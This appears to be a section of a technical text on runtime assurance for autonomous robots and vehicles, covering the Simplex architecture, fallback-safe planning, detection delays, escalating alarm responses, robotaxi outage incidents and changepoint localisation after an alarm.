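In the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, a complex controller runs the system until a decision module hands control to a simple, verified one. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

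*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a set of safe states recoverable if the simple controller keeps the system in the set from any starting state in it. A common rule is to shrink this set by the furthest the system can travel in one time step, and to switch to the simple controller as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

Engineers disagree about how much to prove about the backup. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school puts most of the verification effort into the backup and the switching logic, while another requires no proof of the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks at run time. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the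 networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

The two controllers also must not fail together. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee is lost if an operating system fault crashes the safety controller or the decision module. Learned world models add another shared component. Wang and colleagues warn of common-mode failures when a system's predictions and actions, or its predictions and evaluations, come from the same internal representation.

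Simplex protects against a bad controller, but the recoverable set comes from a model. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 25 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road, but takes 100 metres at 2 m/s² on ice. A decision module that uses the dry-road figure on ice will switch 75 metres too late. After an alarm about the road, the module should use a recoverable set computed for the wider model.

Always using the wider model would be safe, but the system would switch far too often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this switching for a mobile robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Before deployment, they divide the range of possible parameters into parts and certify a recoverable region for each. At runtime, the decision module assembles the region that fits the current situation, and it can switch between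 several verified controllers. Its computation takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than 10% of the control period. An engineer could use a monitor's confidence interval to determine which parts of the parameter range apply.

### Planning that keeps a way out

A fallback is useless if the robot can no longer reach it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a main controller that keeps the fallback reachable. The controller is for robots that locate themselves with a neural network, which may fail on unfamiliar images. A recovery set contains states in which the robot stays safe without the network. For a drone, one such state is being on the ground in a field.

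At each step, the controller computes two plans with the same first action. One pursues the task, and the other reaches a recovery set within a fixed number of steps. If the alarm comes after that action, the robot follows the rest of the recovery plan. That plan uses only measurements that Sinha and colleagues assume are always accurate, such as the drone's speed and orientation from its internal sensors.

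In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road. It kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and switched to a site on the far side once it found a plan to reach it. A drone that looked for a landing plan only after its vision failed came down on the road.

Sinha and colleagues calibrate their monitor on recorded runs in which the position error exceeded a set tolerance. The calibration limits how often the monitor fails to raise an alarm by the first step at which this happens. A 5% limit requires at least 20 of these runs, and it holds only if new faults resemble the recorded ones. They tested the monitor on simulated aircraft that taxi down a runway and brake to a stop after an alarm. With 100 calibration runs, the monitor caused almost no unnecessary stops at the 5% limit. At a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway in the test runs, and more than 80% of those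 that stopped would otherwise have failed.

### How early the alarm must come

A monitor of transition probabilities can't meet this requirement, because it needs many steps to collect its evidence. The fallback has to stay reachable for longer. Let d be the detection delay in a particular run, r the number of steps it takes to switch, and w the number of steps after the change for which the fallback can still bring the robot to safety. The fallback takes control d + r steps after the change, so it works only if

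d + r < w.

Since d varies from run to run, meeting the condition on average is not enough. For an agent moving right in the strong wind from the first step, with α = 0.05, the alarm comes after 21 steps on average. It comes at step 13 in 51% of runs, by step 21 in 75%, and by step 44 in 95%. If switching takes 3 steps and the fallback stays reachable for 25, the average delay satisfies the condition, but a quarter of the alarms come too late. For 95% of alarms to come in time, the fallback must stay reachable for 48 steps.

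The engineer has to compute w for the changed world, because the wind also carries the agent towards the drop faster. The same condition gives the safety margin for Simplex. A robot that moves at up to 2 metres per second and takes ten readings a second needs a margin of 0.2 metres if it can detect the danger in one step, and 9.4 metres if detection and switching take 47 steps.

Switching may be slow when the system has to work out what the alarm means. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a robot that compares each observation with its past experience and flags unusual ones within a single step. A language model then takes up to K steps to decide whether the anomaly is dangerous and which recovery set to use. The planner keeps several recovery plans whose actions are identical during those K steps, so all of them are still available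 when the model decides. The robot usually slows down while it waits, then either resumes its task or commits to the chosen recovery set.

### Responses that grow with the evidence

A monitor can also start with a mild response and reserve drastic ones for stronger evidence. Ville's inequality applies to every threshold on the same gambler's wealth, so using several thresholds doesn't require splitting α. The table shows one possible scheme, with approximate mean delays for the strong wind.

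| Wealth | Response | Largest chance of a needless response | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | slow down, test the fallback | 25% | 10 steps |
| 20 | go to the nearest recovery set | 5% | 21 |
| 1,000 | end the mission | 0.1% | 48 |

The early response must cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, because it may be unnecessary in up to a quarter of missions. Whether slowing down reduces the distance travelled before detection depends on how the evidence arrives. A car whose sensors take ten readings a second collects more readings per metre when it drives slowly. An agent on the line that moves half as often also collects evidence half as fast, so it gets just as close to the drop before the alarm, though it covers less distance during the switch.

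### When the fallback fails on the road

In October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a crash. Pulling over usually reduces risk because it takes a car out of traffic, but it assumes that the car can move without hurting anyone. With a person caught by the car, staying still would have been safer. The system therefore needed to check the fallback's assumption before moving the car again. The consequences reached the whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) recounts that regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations.

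On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the intersection. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

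This fallback depended on someone answering soon and on the car being able to wait safely in the road until then. According to Waymo, the fallback had worked in smaller outages. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that during this outage, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from reaching an active fire.

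Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and each answer takes one minute. Ten people can answer 600 requests an hour, three times as many as they get. If the lights then go out, each car asks again after ten minutes of driving. The ten people can answer each car only once every 100 minutes, so the cars spend about 90 of every 100 minutes waiting. In the timing condition, r has risen from one minute to about 90, although nothing about any single car has changed. An engineer should therefore compute r for when the whole fleet raises the alarm at once.

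Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also wants a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue. Without one, stopping in a traffic lane might qualify.

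Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This improves the main controller's model and reduces the need for the fallback. During the outage, Waymo also paused the service, had the cars park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Cyprus Mail quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants the federal government to make sure backup remote operations exist for catastrophic failures.

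A car that waits for help also needs enough energy to wait and a stopping place that stays safe. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) relays a report of cars that stalled during floods, when rising water can make a safe stopping place unsafe.

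### Finding out when the change happened

Before the robot returns to service, the engineer needs to know which data came from before the change and which came from after it. The last step at which CUSUM was zero gives a quick estimate of when the change happened, but no margin of error. Ordinary margins of error don't apply because the alarm determined when the data ended.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, solve this with conformal martingales. For every possible time of change t, they test two stretches of data:

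- The data from t to the alarm should be exchangeable. If the change came later than t, this stretch mixes old and new data.
- The data before t, read backwards, should also be exchangeable. If the change came earlier than t, new data have got into this stretch.

A time stays on the list if neither gambler's wealth exceeds its threshold. For an error probability of β per gambler, the threshold is 1/(βs), where s is the chance that the monitor raises no alarm before t if nothing changes. The threshold includes s because the list only has to be right in runs where the alarm follows the change. By Ville's inequality, a gambler wrongly rejects the true time with probability at most βs. Since these runs have probability s, the error probability within them is at most βs/s = β. With β = 0.05 and s = 0.8, the threshold is 25, compared with 20 without s. In practice, s has to be estimated separately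 from the ranks being tested.

With a run-length target, the alarm may come before any change, so no method can guarantee that the list contains the true change time in a given share of all runs. With β = 0.05, the two gamblers' error rates add up to at most 10%, so the list contains the true time in at least 90% of the runs with no alarm before the change. If the lifetime false-alarm probability is also limited to 5%, the list contains the true time in at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all runs that have a change.

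The method works with any detector and doesn't require knowing the distribution before or after the change. But it does require the data on each side of the change to be exchangeable, so it can't be used on the agent's positions. If the model gives exact probabilities, an earlier method by Saha and Ramdas can use them.

### A new model and a new proof

Suppose the wind rises at step 1,000, the alarm comes at step 1,064, and the list runs from 985 to 1,020. The engineer can treat the data before step 985 as calm and the last 44 moves as windy. If those 44 moves were all to the right and 42 succeeded, a 95% confidence sequence still allows any success probability from about 0.78 to more than 0.99. These moves may also exaggerate the change, because the monitor stopped when the evidence was strongest. Data collected after the alarm avoid this bias. In the strong wind, about 120 new moves to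 the right are enough to exclude success probabilities below 0.85.

A parked robot collects no such data, and a robot that only retreats collects data only on left moves. The engineer therefore has to let the robot make the other moves, either under supervision or with enough room that a failed move is safe.

The new intervals give a new robust model, which needs a new proof, and that proof may fail. If the specification requires the robot to cover ten cells to the left in 40 steps on average, but the wind makes the trip take 100, more data will not make the specification provable. The engineer then has to change the policy or the specification, or keep the robot off the line when it is windy.

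Some designs return control to the main controller automatically. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) does so after the verified controller has run long enough to stabilise the robot. This makes sense after a brief disturbance, but the model can still be wrong once the robot is stable. Sinha and colleagues' design has no way to return to normal operation after a fault.

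### Restarting the test

The new test starts with a wealth of 1 at the first observation after the engineer has frozen the new model, because data used to fit the model can't count as a fresh test of it.

If the model was right all along, restarting at the same level α keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm at most α, because the monitor restarts only after a false alarm has already occurred. Real changes can raise that chance, because each new model needs another test with its own risk of a false alarm.

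The engineer can keep the total within α by giving the kth test a share of α/(k(k + 1)), the same rule that divided the limit among starting times. With α = 0.05, the tenth test has a threshold of 2,200. If the strong wind blows from the start of that test, detection takes about 53 steps instead of 21. The confidence intervals of each new model can also fail, so their error probabilities need shares of the same total. With a run-length target, the engineer doesn't need to divide anything, because the average time to a false alarm is at least γ steps after each restart.
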